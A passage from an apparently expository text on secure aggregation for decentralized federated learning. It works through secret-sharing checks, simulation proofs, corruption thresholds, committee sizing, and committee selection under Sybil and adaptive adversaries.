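The members must also mask the product before opening it, for example with the random polynomials that BGW uses in multiplication, because the unmasked products can reveal A's vote. A's shares are 4, 7, 10 and 13. If each member multiplies its share by one minus that share, the products are −12, −42, −90 and −156. These lie on the curve −3*z* − 9*z*², where *z* is the member's number, and the value at zero is 0, as it should be. Only two lines could have produced this curve: 1 + 3*z*, which hides a vote of 1, and −3*z*, which hides a vote of 0. Member 2 holds the share 7, which fits only 1 + 3*z*, so it would learn that A's vote is 1. Touat and colleagues run a complete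 BGW multiplication for every vote, which gives the members fresh shares of the product and hides the original line.

#### Batching the checks

A model with a million parameters needs a million of these checks per peer. Franzese and colleagues combine them. The members draw a random weight *r*ᵢ for each shared number *x*ᵢ and open only the weighted sum

*r*₁*x*₁(1 − *x*₁) + *r*₂*x*₂(1 − *x*₂) + …

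If every *x*ᵢ is a vote, the sum is zero. Without the weights, errors could cancel. Suppose a peer shares 5 for one parameter and 14 for another. The products are −20 and 14×(−13) = −182, which is 20 modulo 101, so an unweighted sum would be zero and the peer would pass. With weights, the sum is 20(*r*₂ − *r*₁), which is zero only if the two weights are equal. The chance of that is 1 in 101 here and about one in four billion with a modulus near 2³². Running the check twice with fresh weights squares the chance. The members must draw the weights after they receive the shares, since a peer that knew them in advance could choose false votes whose weighted errors cancel.

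Franzese and colleagues write that the members build the shares of this sum locally. The members can apply the weights and add locally, but they must also multiply *x*ᵢ by 1 − *x*ᵢ, an operation RSA itself doesn't need, and this doubles the degree of the polynomial. In the paper's committee of 46, up to 22 members may be corrupt. Opening a product would take 45 shares, but only 24 are guaranteed to come from honest members, so the members need further interaction or help from the peer.

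Boneh, Boyle and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs on Secret-Shared Data via Fully Linear PCPs*, whom Franzese and colleagues cite for the technique, supply that help. They point out that random weights alone can check only linear relations, and they have the peer do the multiplying in advance. The idea extends a method from Prio. For two votes, 1 and 0, it can work like this:

1. The peer picks a random number, say 4, and finds the polynomial *f* that equals 4 at zero, 1 at one and 0 at two. In this case *f*(*z*) = (*z* − 2)².
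2. It computes *h* = *f*(1 − *f*), and shares the random number and the coefficients of *h* with the members.
3. The members check that *h* is zero at one and two, which it must be if both votes are valid.
4. They pick a random point, say 5, and open *f*(5) = 9 and *h*(5) = 29. Then they check in the open that 9×(1 − 9) = −72, which is indeed 29 modulo 101.

The members can do all of this on their shares with additions and public multipliers. A peer with a false vote has to share an *h* that is zero at a point where *f*(1 − *f*) is not. Two different polynomials of degree four agree at four points at most, so testing a random point usually exposes the peer. The random number at the start keeps *f*(5) from revealing anything about the votes. With a million votes, the polynomials could agree at two million points, and a cheat would pass about once in 2,000 attempts with a modulus near 2³².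 Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest using a modulus of about 2¹²⁸ or repeating the test.

A cheating peer may also have accomplices on the committee. In Prio, the servers are sure to catch false inputs only if all of them are honest. Assuming this may be reasonable for a handful of known operators, but not for randomly drawn peers. Boneh and colleagues give versions of the check that still reject false claims when the cheating peer colludes with fewer than half of the verifiers, provided the shares are in a form that resists tampering.

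#### When a check fails

Franzese and colleagues' protocol outline does not specify what the committee does after a failed check. Touat and colleagues replace the rejected value with zero and continue, so a malicious peer cannot stop the round by submitting an invalid value. Under RSA, this would turn the rejected value into a vote to lower the parameter. If C had shared 5, the total after replacement would be 3 and the net vote 1, as if C had voted 0. Leaving C out would give four votes, three of them to raise the parameter, and a net vote of 2×3 − 4 = 2. Either way, C has no more influence than a peer that votes honestly. But the members have to batch the checks separately for each peer, or they will know only that somebody cheated, not who.

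### Opening the total and delivering it

The members now compute F^R. Each adds up its column and announces the total. The totals are 27, 51, 75 and 99, which lie on the line 3 + 24*z*, so the sum of the votes is 3 and the net vote is 2×3 − 5 = 1. Three peers voted to raise the parameter and two to lower it, so it rises by one step of size *ηλ*, apart from the effect of the penalty term. The members open only this sum and the results of the checks.

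If a corrupt member D announces a false total, such as 80 instead of 75, the other three totals still lie on one line and D's does not, so everyone can discard D's total. A false line cannot pass through three of the four points, because at least two of those three would be honest totals, and two points determine a line. D also cannot drop C's vote or count E's twice without moving its total off the line.

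Finally, every member sends the result to every peer, and each peer accepts the version that most members report. This stops a corrupt member from giving some peers a false model, which is possible in the three-member scheme of Kanagavelu and colleagues.

### What the security theorem proves

Franzese and colleagues prove that, if the underlying MPC scheme is secure, the protocol is secure against malicious peers and committee members for any rule that fits the template. They use *simulation*, which Lindell (2017) describes in *How To Simulate It* as a comparison between the real world and an ideal world that is secure by definition. In the ideal world here, the trustworthy helper computes F^P and F^R. An adversary in that world can only choose the updates of the peers it controls and see the result.

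The proof has to show that the real protocol gives the adversary no further advantage. It constructs a *simulator*, an algorithm that runs in the ideal world without access to the honest peers' votes. The simulator has to produce a fake run of the protocol that the adversary cannot tell from a real one. If it succeeds, the adversary learns nothing from the messages in a real run beyond the result, because the adversary could have generated equally convincing messages itself.

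According to Lindell, the simulator must produce a convincing view, extract the inputs the adversary actually uses, and make the view fit the resulting output. The worked round shows how it can do each. Suppose the adversary controls E, who is also member 4.

In the real round, E receives the shares 13, 33, 20 and 9. The simulator has no access to the votes behind them, so it sends E four random numbers, say 71, 2, 50 and 18. One share of a random line is a random number, so E cannot tell the simulated shares from real ones.

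The simulator must then find E's vote. It plays the honest members, so it receives the shares that E sends them, which are 6, 12 and 18. These lie on a line whose value at zero is 0, so E's vote is 0. The simulator gives the helper an update that would produce this vote, and the helper adds the real votes of the others and returns 3.

The simulator must then choose totals for members 1 to 3 that lead to 3. E's total is 71 + 2 + 50 + 18 + 24 = 165, or 64 modulo 101. Only one line has the value 3 at zero and 64 at four, and it gives 94, 84 and 74 for the other members. E sees four totals on a line that leads to the right answer, just as in a real round. The simulated totals have exactly the same probability distribution as the real ones, so no amount of computing power would help E tell them apart.

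The published proof is much more condensed than this. It lists what the simulator does at each step and treats the zero-knowledge proofs and the MPC protocol as ideal components. It relies on *universal composability*, a standard under which components that are secure separately remain secure when combined. The theorem's guarantee therefore depends on how secure the developer's chosen components are. Touat and colleagues write out the comparison in full for the sharing and checking step of GISKARD. Their simulator gives the corrupt members shares of zero on behalf of every honest peer, and they prove that the two worlds match exactly.

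### What the theorem assumes and leaves out

The theorem requires private, authenticated channels between the peers. Without them, an eavesdropper who intercepted A's first two shares, 4 and 7, could extend the line back to zero and read A's vote, and an impostor could submit votes in A's name.

It also requires a limit on the proportion of corrupt peers, and a draw that does not put too many of them on the committee. The protocol does not measure how many peers are corrupt, so the participants have to judge this themselves. In the proof, the simulator aborts if the draw selects too many corrupt peers, and Franzese and colleagues choose the committee size so that this almost never happens. Secrecy in their implementation also depends on the adversary having limited computing power, because they stretch short random seeds into longer ones to save communication.

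Touat and colleagues state two further conditions for their protocol that also matter for committees in general. The adversary must choose whom to corrupt before the protocol starts, and messages between honest parties must arrive within a known time. An adversary who could choose after the committee was drawn would need to corrupt only a few of its members rather than a large share of all the peers. Without a time limit, members could not tell whether a silent member was corrupt or just slow.

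Even when all these conditions hold, the result itself can reveal information. If the sum of the votes had been 5, everyone would know that every peer had voted 1. The theorem does not rule this out, because the helper would have announced the same sum. For the same reason, it does not rule out the finished model revealing information about the training data. Franzese and colleagues leave differential privacy, the usual remedy, to future work.

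The theorem also doesn't cover votes that are valid but dishonest. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh note about their own checks that a system can reject a car's reported speed of 100,000 km/h, but not a plausible speed that is false. If A had voted 0 against the evidence of its own data, the total would have been 2 and the net vote −1, and the parameter would have moved the wrong way. The proof doesn't assume that the aggregation rule is robust, so it would also hold for a rule whose result a single poisoned update could corrupt.

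## Corruption thresholds and the size of the committee

The protocol determines how large the corruption threshold *t* can be relative to *m*. That ratio and the share of corrupt peers determine how large the committee has to be.

### What each threshold buys

In the worked round, four members could correct one false total, while three could detect it but not tell who had sent it. Suppose members 1, 2 and 3 hold the totals 27, 51 and 75, and member 3 waits for the others before announcing 79. The three announced totals don't lie on one line, so at least one is false. The totals from members 1 and 2 give a sum of 3 votes, those from 1 and 3 give 1, and those from 2 and 3 give 96. With five voters, 96 is impossible, but 3 and 1 are both plausible. Member 1 therefore can't tell whether member 2 or member 3 lied.

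Two different polynomials of degree *t* agree at no more than *t* points, so two different valid sets of *m* shares differ in at least *m* − *t* places. Tampering with fewer than *m* − *t* shares is therefore always detectable. Correcting the shares is possible only if fewer than half of *m* − *t* shares are false, because the altered set must still be closer to the true polynomial than to any other.

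In a committee of 46 members, the largest *t* that leaves an honest majority is 22. Any two valid sets of shares then differ in at least 24 places, so the members can detect up to 23 false shares but correct only 11. If all 22 corrupt members lie, the others will notice, but ordinary decoding won't recover the result. To correct *t* false shares, *t* must be less than *m*/3, which for 46 members means at most 15. Within that limit, the members can use standard error-correction algorithms, which find the right polynomial without trying every combination of shares. BGW, the protocol that Touat and colleagues build on, is secure up to this limit even against an adversary with unlimited computing power.

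#### Between a third and a half

With fewer than *m*/2 corrupt members, the honest ones hold at least *t* + 1 correct shares, which is enough to recover the secret, but they need a way to recognise the correct shares, such as authentication. Suppose a peer gives member 3 the share 10 with a tag of 80, and gives member 1 a secret key consisting of 6 and 20. Member 1 can check that 6×10 + 20 = 80. To announce 11 instead, member 3 needs the tag 86, but it doesn't know that the multiplier is 6. Its chance of guessing right is 1 in 101, or about one in four billion with a modulus near 2³².

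The other way uses a *broadcast channel*, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message. The peer broadcasts commitments to the coefficients of its polynomial, and anyone can check a single share against them. The committee can build such a channel out of private messages if fewer than a third of its members are corrupt. Otherwise, it needs a prior arrangement, such as a public key infrastructure.

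Franzese and colleagues attribute correct recovery to verifiable secret sharing. With 46 members and up to 22 corrupt, this must be a version that lets members check each share individually. If a developer used plain Shamir shares instead, 12 members submitting false shares could halt the protocol.

#### A corrupt majority

Some protocols keep inputs secret even if all members but one are corrupt, but they give up *fairness*, the guarantee that if the corrupt parties learn the result, the honest ones do too. Asharov, Lindell and Zarosim (2013) note that no protocol can guarantee fairness in general without an honest majority, a limit that goes back to Richard Cleve's 1986 proof about coin flipping. Intuitively, with two parties, neither knows the result at the start and both know it at the end, so after some message one knows more about it than the other and can stop there. With an honest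 majority, the remaining parties could finish without the one that stopped.

Losing fairness is less serious in model training than in an auction, because the peers can repeat a round. But a corrupt member can stop the repeated round too, and the peers can't exclude that member unless the protocol identifies it.

A protocol designed for an honest majority does not provide even this weaker guarantee when the majority is corrupt. Asharov and colleagues write that known protocols of this kind then fail completely, and the adversary can learn the honest parties' inputs. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which failure to accept.

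#### Why Giskard requires a quarter

Touat and colleagues set a stricter limit for GISKARD of fewer than *m*/4 corrupt members per committee. They say that both their faster multiplication method and the way they form committees require this limit.

The first reason is that the same arithmetic gives a lower threshold for products. Product shares lie on a polynomial of degree 2*t*, so two valid sets of them may differ in as few as *m* − 2*t* places. Correcting *t* false shares requires 2*t* to be less than *m* − 2*t*, so *t* must be less than *m*/4. BGW can multiply with up to a third of the members corrupt, but each member then has to prove that it multiplied its own shares correctly. That proof is unnecessary when fewer than a quarter are corrupt, because error correction can fix the false shares.

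The second reason is that the peers have to agree on a random seed before they can form committees, and the agreement protocol GISKARD uses tolerates corruption of slightly less than a quarter of all peers. GISKARD's aggregation rule, an approximate median, could withstand poisoned inputs from just under half of the peers, so the limit of a quarter comes from the cryptography.

### Reading and blocking

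If *t* + 1 members collude, they can read every update of the round, because every peer sends its shares to the same committee. The honest members can't detect this, because the colluders follow the protocol and pool their shares in private. The colluders could also pool their shares years later if they kept them.

Raising *t* makes this harder but also makes the result easier to block, because recovering anything takes *t* + 1 shares. With 46 members, plain Shamir sharing gives the following limits.

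| *t* | Colluders needed to read updates | False shares the members can correct | False shares they can always detect | Absent members needed to block recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 12 | 17 | 34 | 35 |
| 15 | 16 | 15 | 30 | 31 |
| 22 | 23 | 11 | 23 | 24 |
| 30 | 31 | 7 | 15 | 16 |
| 45 | 46 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The number of members needed to read and the number needed to block add up to *m* + 1, so any gain in secrecy reduces availability by the same amount. An honest majority, with *t* just under *m*/2, makes the two numbers almost equal. In the last row, any 46 numbers form a valid set of shares, so detecting a false share depends entirely on authentication.

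Mehmood and colleagues set two separate thresholds in DisAgg. The corruption threshold is the number of colluding Aggregators that the sharing can withstand, and the reconstruction threshold is the number of shares the server needs. Their 2⁻⁴⁰ limit applies to the corruption threshold, and they set a separate limit on the chance that too few Aggregators remain to supply the shares the server needs. The gap between the thresholds determines how many parameters fit into one share, so packing more parameters into each share reduces the tolerance for collusion and dropouts.

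### From the share of corrupt peers to a committee size

Suppose a fraction *p* of the peers is corrupt and the committee has *m* randomly drawn members. If each seat is corrupt with probability *p*, independently of the others, the number of corrupt members *X* follows the binomial distribution:

Pr[*X* = *k*] = C(*m*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ᵐ⁻ᵏ

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *m* seats. The failure probability is the sum of these terms over every *k* greater than *t*.

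If 10% of peers are corrupt, a committee of three has a 2.8% chance (3×0.01×0.9 + 0.001) of including two or more corrupt members. A committee of five has a 0.86% chance of including three or more. The chance of a corrupt majority keeps falling roughly exponentially as the committee grows, and the committee is large enough once that chance drops below 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion.

Franzese and colleagues derived their committee sizes of 46 and 121 in this way, assuming that 10% of peers are corrupt. The committee of 46 is for rules that need an honest majority, and the committee of 121 is for FLTrust, which needs more than two-thirds of the members to be honest. Recomputing the sums shows that both committees are slightly too small to meet the guarantee stated in the paper.

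With 46 members, the chance of 24 or more corrupt members is 8.6 × 10⁻¹³, just under the limit of 9.1 × 10⁻¹³. This calculation treats a tie of 23 corrupt and 23 honest members as safe. The chance of 23 or more corrupt members is 8.2 × 10⁻¹², nine times the limit. In a tie, the 23 corrupt members can read every update if *t* is 22. If *t* is 23, they can't read the updates, but the 23 honest members are one share short of recovering the result without them. In both cases, the peers may receive two versions of the model, each from half of the committee, with no majority to follow.

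A strict honest majority needs a committee of 49 members, which lowers the chance of failure to 5.6 × 10⁻¹³. Neither 47 nor 48 members is enough. Both sizes tolerate 23 corrupt members, but the 48th member adds another chance of drawing a corrupt one, so odd sizes make sense.

For FLTrust, a committee of 121 can tolerate 40 corrupt members. The chance of 41 or more is 9.35 × 10⁻¹³, which is 3% above the limit. The smallest committee that tolerates 41 has 124 members, and it meets the limit. Under GISKARD's stricter rule, the committee would need 265 members at the same level of corruption.

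These corrections matter to a developer who copies the number 46 into a system whose proof assumes a strict majority. Otherwise they would make little practical difference, since one chance in 120 billion is still tiny.

### How the size grows with corruption

A simple argument gives a good estimate without adding up the whole sum. Consider any particular outcome of the draw in which at least half of the seats are corrupt. When *p* is below one half, its probability is at most *p*(1 − *p*) raised to the power *m*/2. There are at most 2ᵐ outcomes, so

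Pr[*X* ≥ *m*/2] ≤ (2√(*p*(1 − *p*)))ᵐ

With 10% corrupt peers, the number in brackets is 2×√0.09 = 0.6, so each additional member multiplies the bound by 0.6. With 40% corrupt peers, it is 0.98, so each additional member lowers the bound by only about 2%.

The usual way to write the same bound is e^(−*m*·*D*), where *D*(½‖*p*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a group that is half corrupt departs from the expected share *p*. For a general threshold *θ*, such as one third,

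*D*(*θ*‖*p*) = *θ* ln(*θ*/*p*) + (1 − *θ*) ln((1 − *θ*)/(1 − *p*))

Setting the bound equal to 2⁻⁴⁰ gives *m* ≈ 40 ln 2 / *D* ≈ 27.7 / *D*. The table lists these sizes, along with the exact binomial sizes for a strict majority.

| Corrupt peers | Honest majority, estimate | Honest majority, exact | Over two-thirds honest, estimate | Over three-quarters honest, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54 | 49 | 138 | 300 |
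| 20% | 124 | 111 | 569 | 3,756 |
| 30% | 318 | 285 | 10,691 | Impossible |
| 40% | 1,358 | 1,217 | Impossible | Impossible |

The total number of peers does not appear in the formula, so a committee of 49 is large enough for ten thousand peers or ten million. Touat and colleagues also find that the committee size required for GISKARD stays stable as the network grows, as long as at most a fifth of the peers are corrupt.

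The required committee size depends mainly on the gap between the corrupt share of the population and the threshold. Near the threshold, halving the gap roughly quadruples the committee. If the committee needs an honest majority, raising the corrupt share from 30% to 40% halves the gap from 20 percentage points to 10 and increases the estimated size from 318 to 1,358. Once the corrupt share reaches the threshold, no size works, because a larger sample only resembles the population more closely.

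Blockchain committees also have to grow as the share of corrupt participants rises. *Blockene* (2020), a blockchain that runs on phones, needs an average committee of 820 phones if 20% of phones are corrupt, 2,000 at 25% and 14,000 at 30%. Its safety rule is different and also involves servers, and these figures allow for 80% of the servers being corrupt. The sizes are still not far from the estimates for a two-thirds honest committee, which are about 570, 1,600 and 10,700.

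A protocol that needs only one honest committee member can use a much smaller committee than one that needs an honest majority. With 10% of peers corrupt, 13 members are enough to make an entirely corrupt committee less likely than 2⁻⁴⁰. With 40% corrupt, 31 are enough, compared with 1,217 for an honest majority. But any corrupt member can then stop the round. At 10% corruption, a committee of 13 has no corrupt members only a quarter of the time. At 40%, a committee of 31 is entirely honest about once in 7.5 million draws, so an attacker could stop practically every round. Small committees of this type suit groups that expect few attackers and can expel the ones they catch.

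### Drawing from a small group

The binomial formula assumes that every seat is drawn from the whole population, so the same peer could be chosen twice. In a real draw, each corrupt peer who gets a seat leaves one fewer corrupt peer for the remaining seats. The exact probabilities therefore come from the *hypergeometric* distribution, which describes draws without replacement.

With few peers, this makes a large difference. If exactly 10 of 100 peers are corrupt, any committee of 21 has an honest majority, because even if it includes all 10 corrupt peers, the other 11 members are honest. Likewise, 31 members are always enough for a rule that needs more than two-thirds to be honest, and 41 for more than three-quarters. Franzese and colleagues ran some of their timing tests with 100 peers and a committee of 121 for FLTrust, so the committee was larger than the group it was meant to be drawn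 from. That doesn't invalidate the timings, but a real group of 100 peers would need only a quarter as many members.

The difference shrinks as the network grows. With 100 corrupt peers among 1,000, a strict majority requires a committee of 45, compared with 49 under the binomial formula. With 10,000 peers, both methods give 49.

The binomial formula is always safe to use. *Biscotti* (2018) calls it a loose upper bound because each peer is limited to one vote on a committee. The exponential bound also holds for draws without replacement. *An Efficient and Robust Committee Structure for Sharding Blockchain* (2021) applies it to a network of 4,000 computers, of which 1,333 are corrupt. In this network, the exact chance that corrupt members fill at least half of a 240-member committee is just under 2.8 × 10⁻⁸. The paper also gives a shortened bound of e^(−*m*/12) for a committee of *m* members,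 but this is wrong because at 240 members it equals 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is less than the exact chance. When a third of the network is corrupt, the bound should be about e^(−*m*/17).

The right formula depends on what the participants know. *Carnot* (2023), a paper on a blockchain consensus protocol, shows that the hypergeometric distribution applies when the number of corrupt computers is fixed. If each computer is instead corrupt independently with the same probability, averaging over the possible numbers of corrupt computers gives exactly the binomial distribution. A group that is sure no more than 10 of its 100 members are corrupt can use a committee of 21. If it only believes that each member has a 10% chance of being corrupt, a committee of 21 has a corrupt majority about once in 740,000 draws, and the group should use 49.

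Small consortia benefit most from this distinction. If twenty hospitals are confident that at most two of them are corrupt, they need only five committee members, whereas the binomial formula would require more members than there are hospitals.

### Risk over many rounds

A limit of 2⁻⁴⁰ applies to one draw, but training takes a thousand rounds or more. If the peers draw a new committee each round, the chances over 1,000 rounds add up to at most 1,000 × 2⁻⁴⁰, which is about 2⁻³⁰, or one in a billion. Keeping the total below 2⁻⁴⁰ requires a limit of about 2⁻⁵⁰ per draw. With 10% corrupt peers, that raises the committee from 49 members to 63.

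Failure probabilities also add up across committees working at the same time. Touat and colleagues multiply the failure probability of one GISKARD committee by the number of committees in the tree and require the product to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰. In the sharding example, the total failure probability for up to 20 committees is about 6 × 10⁻⁷.

*Biscotti* sets a higher limit, requiring the chance of a corrupt majority to be less than 0.01 per round because its experiments last 100 rounds. At exactly 0.01, with independent draws, the chance of at least one corrupt majority in 100 rounds would be 63%. The limit keeps the expected number of corrupt committees below one, which is far weaker than making any corrupt committee unlikely. *Biscotti* points out that an adversary with a majority could accept poisoned updates or recover an individual peer's updates, and a single corrupt round is enough to recover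 a peer's updates.

The peers could also draw one committee and keep it throughout, as Kanagavelu and colleagues did. The chance of failure would then stay at 2⁻⁴⁰, but a failure would expose all 1,000 rounds instead of one, so the expected number of exposed rounds would be the same as with a new committee each round. A permanent committee also gives attackers a fixed target.

### What the calculation takes for granted

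All these committee sizes depend on three assumptions: the participants know what fraction of peers is corrupt, the committee is drawn uniformly at random, and the adversary chose whom to corrupt before the draw.

The corrupt share of peers is the hardest number to establish, because a semi-honest peer behaves exactly like an honest one and so can't be counted. Mehmood and colleagues assume 10% in most of their experiments and the sharding paper assumes just under a third, but both figures are design choices rather than measurements. Peers can also be corrupted in groups. If a third of the hospitals in a network use the same software and an attacker finds a flaw in it, the corrupt share can jump from zero to a third at once. Drawing members at random protects against an unlucky selection, but the committee can still be unsafe if the estimate of the corrupt share in the whole population is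 wrong.

The table shows what happens to a committee of 49, sized for an estimated 10% corruption, when the true share is higher.

| True share of corrupt peers | Chance of a corrupt majority in one draw | Chance of at least one in 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1.8 trillion | 1 in 1.8 billion |
| 15% | 1 in 260 million | 1 in 260,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 770,000 | 1 in 770 |
| 30% | 1 in 600 | 81% |

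The committee is still reasonably safe if the share of corrupt participants is twice what was assumed, but at three times it will probably have a corrupt majority at some point during training. Suppose the participants are 99% sure that the share is 10% but allow a 1% chance that it is 30%. The chance of at least one corrupt majority during training is then about 0.8%, almost all of it from the less likely case. The difference between 46 and 49 members is negligible by comparison. Participants with such doubts would do better to size the committee for 30%, which takes 285 members, than to demand a failure probability below 2⁻⁴⁰ based on an optimistic estimate.

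The other two premises are that an adversary cannot secretly discard unfavourable draws and cannot corrupt peers after the draw. Discarding a million such draws would raise a risk of 2⁻⁴⁰ to about 2⁻²⁰. An adversary who could corrupt peers after the draw would need to corrupt only 25 of the 49 members.

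## Drawing the committee and keeping it running

Without a trusted party to draw the committee, the peers have to generate the randomness for the draw themselves, and some of them will try to influence it. The committee then has to finish the round even if members disconnect or deliberately stop responding.

### Commit and reveal

Franzese and colleagues suggest a classic method of joint coin flipping. In the worked round, the committee needed four of the five peers, so the draw only had to pick the one who would sit out. The peers are numbered from 0 (A) to 4 (E).

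1. Each peer secretly picks a random number from 0 to 4. Say A to E pick 3, 1, 4, 0 and 4.
2. Each peer sends all the others a commitment, such as a cryptographic hash of its number and a long random string. The string stops anyone from finding the number by hashing all five candidates.
3. Once all the commitments have arrived, the peers reveal their numbers and strings, and everyone checks them against the hashes.
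4. The numbers add up to 12, which leaves 2 after division by 5, so C sits out.

If A is honest, its number is equally likely to be any of the five, and the other peers can't choose their numbers in response to it. One honest peer is therefore enough to make the sum uniformly random, whatever numbers the others pick. To draw a larger committee, the peers feed all the revealed strings into a hash function and use the output to select the members.

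The peers also need a broadcast channel for the commitments. If a corrupt peer could send different commitments to different peers, honest peers would compute different committees and send their shares to the wrong peers.

### The last peer to reveal

Suppose E is corrupt and waits until the others have revealed 3, 1, 4 and 0. It now knows, before anyone else, that C will sit out. If it would rather have C on the committee, it can pretend that its connection failed. If the others leave out its number, the sum is 8, which leaves a remainder of 3, and D sits out instead. If they start again, E gets a new draw. Either way, E can reject a result it dislikes. Franzese and colleagues do not say what the peers should do when someone withholds a number.

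If the draw leaves out missing numbers, forty corrupt peers who reveal last can choose among 2⁴⁰ possible committees by withholding different subsets of their numbers. If one draw in 2⁴⁰ produces a corrupt majority, they have about a 63% chance of finding such a draw. They can search in private before any of them reveals, and a well-equipped attacker can run the roughly one trillion trial draws this takes. Excluding peers from the committee if they withhold their numbers makes the search harder but doesn't prevent it.

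Restarting with fresh numbers and without the peers that withheld theirs is much safer, because the attacker loses at least one peer each time it discards a draw. An attacker with 100 peers gets at most 101 draws, which raises a risk of 2⁻⁴⁰ to about 2⁻³³. But the draw must also restart when an honest peer fails. If each peer has a 1% chance of losing its connection, twenty hospitals complete the draw on the first attempt 82% of the time, while a thousand phones almost never do.

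Adding rounds of messages can shrink the bias, but Cleve proved in 1986 that no protocol can remove it completely if half or more of the parties may be corrupt.

### Draws that a silent peer cannot spoil

With enough honest peers, secret sharing solves the problem. Each peer uses verifiable secret sharing to distribute shares of its random number, instead of committing to it. Once all the numbers are shared, the peers reveal only the sum. A peer that stops responding after that cannot change the result, because the others already hold enough shares to recover the sum.

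Kanagavelu and colleagues' election by random votes is similar but lacks the redundancy. Recovering the sum of the votes takes a contribution from every peer, so the last one to send can veto the result. Because it knows everyone else's totals, it can also choose its own so that the sum selects an accomplice. Kanagavelu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every peer follows the protocol. A lower sharing threshold and verifiable shares would protect the election against malicious peers too.

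Every peer still has to contact every other peer. The messages are short, but a million peers would need about two trillion of them.

#### Seed agreement in large networks

GISKARD avoids this traffic with a protocol that Touat and colleagues assemble from earlier work on large networks. The peers agree on a short random string, the seed, and to do so each sends and receives an amount of data that grows only with a power of log *n*. A public hash function turns the seed into a shuffled list of peers, and consecutive blocks of the list become committees. Everyone who knows the seed can compute the same committees without further messages.

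The guarantee is weaker than that of a fair coin. The honest peers agree with probability 1 − *n*⁻ᶜ for any constant *c*, so a network of 1,000 peers needs *c* to be slightly above 4 to keep the risk of failure below 2⁻⁴⁰. The protocol also guarantees randomness for only about two-thirds of the seed's bits. In a 60-bit seed, an attacker might control 20. If it could set them after seeing the other 40, it could choose among about a million sets of committees, and the risk of a bad one would rise by the same factor.

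Larger committees can compensate for this. The required size is roughly proportional to the exponent in the failure probability, so lowering the target from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻⁶⁰ makes the committees about 50% larger. Touat and colleagues calculate their committee sizes as if the draw were uniform.

#### A lottery with verifiable tickets

In the Algorand blockchain, each participant works out for itself whether it is on the committee. It applies a *verifiable random function* to a public seed, using its secret key. The output looks random to everyone else, but the participant can prove that it computed the output correctly. If the output falls below a set limit, the participant is on the committee. Participants don't have to exchange messages to make the selection, and they can't retry, because each key allows only one output for a given seed.

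The seed must be unpredictable when participants register their keys. Otherwise, an attacker could generate keys until it found some that would win committee seats.

The size of the committee also varies. If each of 1,000 peers has a 5% chance of winning, the average committee has 50 members, but 40 or 60 would not be unusual. A lottery may draw few honest peers and many corrupt ones at the same time, so its average committee has to be larger than a committee of fixed size. With 10% corrupt peers, the exponential estimate gives an average of 69 members for a lottery, compared with 54 for a fixed size.

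#### The lightest bin

Uriel Feige's 1999 method for choosing a committee needs no cryptography. Every peer publicly picks one of several bins at random, and the peers in the bin with the fewest members form the committee. Corrupt peers can wait to see which bins the honest peers pick, but if too many of them join the same bin, it will no longer be the smallest and won't be chosen. A peer that doesn't pick a bin can't be on the committee.

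Suppose 10,000 peers, a tenth of them corrupt, choose among 33 bins. The lightest bin can't hold more than the average of 303 peers, and about 273 honest peers land in each bin. The attacker gets a majority only if some bin has fewer than about 152 honest peers. A standard bound puts the chance of that at about 2⁻⁴⁰. The method is simple, but it needs a committee of around 300 members instead of 49. The peers also need a broadcast channel, or the attacker could tell different peers that it had picked different bins.

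The secret-shared coin is the natural choice for a consortium of twenty hospitals because it takes only 760 short messages and tolerates up to six corrupt members. A network of phones needs a lottery or seed agreement instead.

### False identities

Every method above draws the committee from a list of identities, so even a fair draw can produce a corrupt majority if one attacker registers many false identities, which is called a *Sybil attack*. In a network of 1,000 peers, 100 of them corrupt, with a committee of 49, adding 286 false peers raises the corrupt share from 10% to 30%. The committee is then likely to have a corrupt majority at least once in 1,000 rounds. With 800 false peers, the attacker controls half the network, and no committee size makes an honest majority likely.

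John Douceur, who described the Sybil attack in 2002, argued that it is practically always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities. The protocols here assume the problem is solved. Franzese and colleagues assume a bounded proportion of adversarial peers. Touat and colleagues assume a public key infrastructure, which doesn't show that two names belong to different people.

The usual defense is admission control. A group of banks, for example, can admit only licensed banks, allow each one identity, and let every member inspect the list. Members must still trust whoever maintains the list to some extent, because that party could add accomplices. But it has far less power than a server, because it never handles updates and members can check the list before training starts. Open networks can instead tie influence to a scarce resource. Algorand weights each participant's chance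 of selection by the money it holds, so splitting one account into a thousand gains nothing. In model training, this would give rich participants more committee seats, whether or not they have useful data.

### Corruption after the draw

The committee sizes so far are for a *static* adversary, which chooses whom to corrupt before the committee is drawn. An *adaptive* adversary can wait to learn who is on the committee and then hack or bribe a majority of its members. Making the committee somewhat larger barely helps, because if an attacker can corrupt any 100 peers, the committee needs at least 201 members to keep an honest majority.

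The peers could give an attacker less time to target committee members by drawing the committee after training, just before they send their shares. In the protocol outline of Franzese and colleagues, the peers draw the committee before training, so the names are public throughout. Nothing in the training depends on who the members are, so the draw can wait. Members can also delete their shares when the round ends, which protects past updates from a later break-in, though not from a member who was already corrupt and kept copies.

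#### Keeping the members secret

In Algorand, an attacker learns who the winners are only when they publish their votes and tickets. By then their work is done, so corrupting them is pointless. An aggregation committee can't copy this directly, because peers have to send shares to its members before the members can do anything.

Later cryptographic work avoids this problem by addressing shares to a committee seat instead of a named peer. A secretly chosen nominator picks a peer at random and, without naming it, publishes a fresh encryption key for messages that only that peer can decrypt. Others can then send shares to the seat without knowing who holds it.

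A corrupt nominator will pick an accomplice, so a seat goes to an honest peer only if the nominator is honest and picks an honest peer. If 10% of peers are corrupt, this happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The committee then has to tolerate a corrupt share of 19%, which takes about 100 members instead of 49. If more than about 29% of peers are corrupt, honest peers hold fewer than half of the seats on average and the method fails.

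#### Speaking only once

A hidden committee member reveals itself when it sends its first message, so it should have no work left after that. Researchers call this model YOSO, for "you only speak once". An MPC protocol usually takes several rounds of messages, so each committee has to pass its shares to another hidden committee when it sends its messages.

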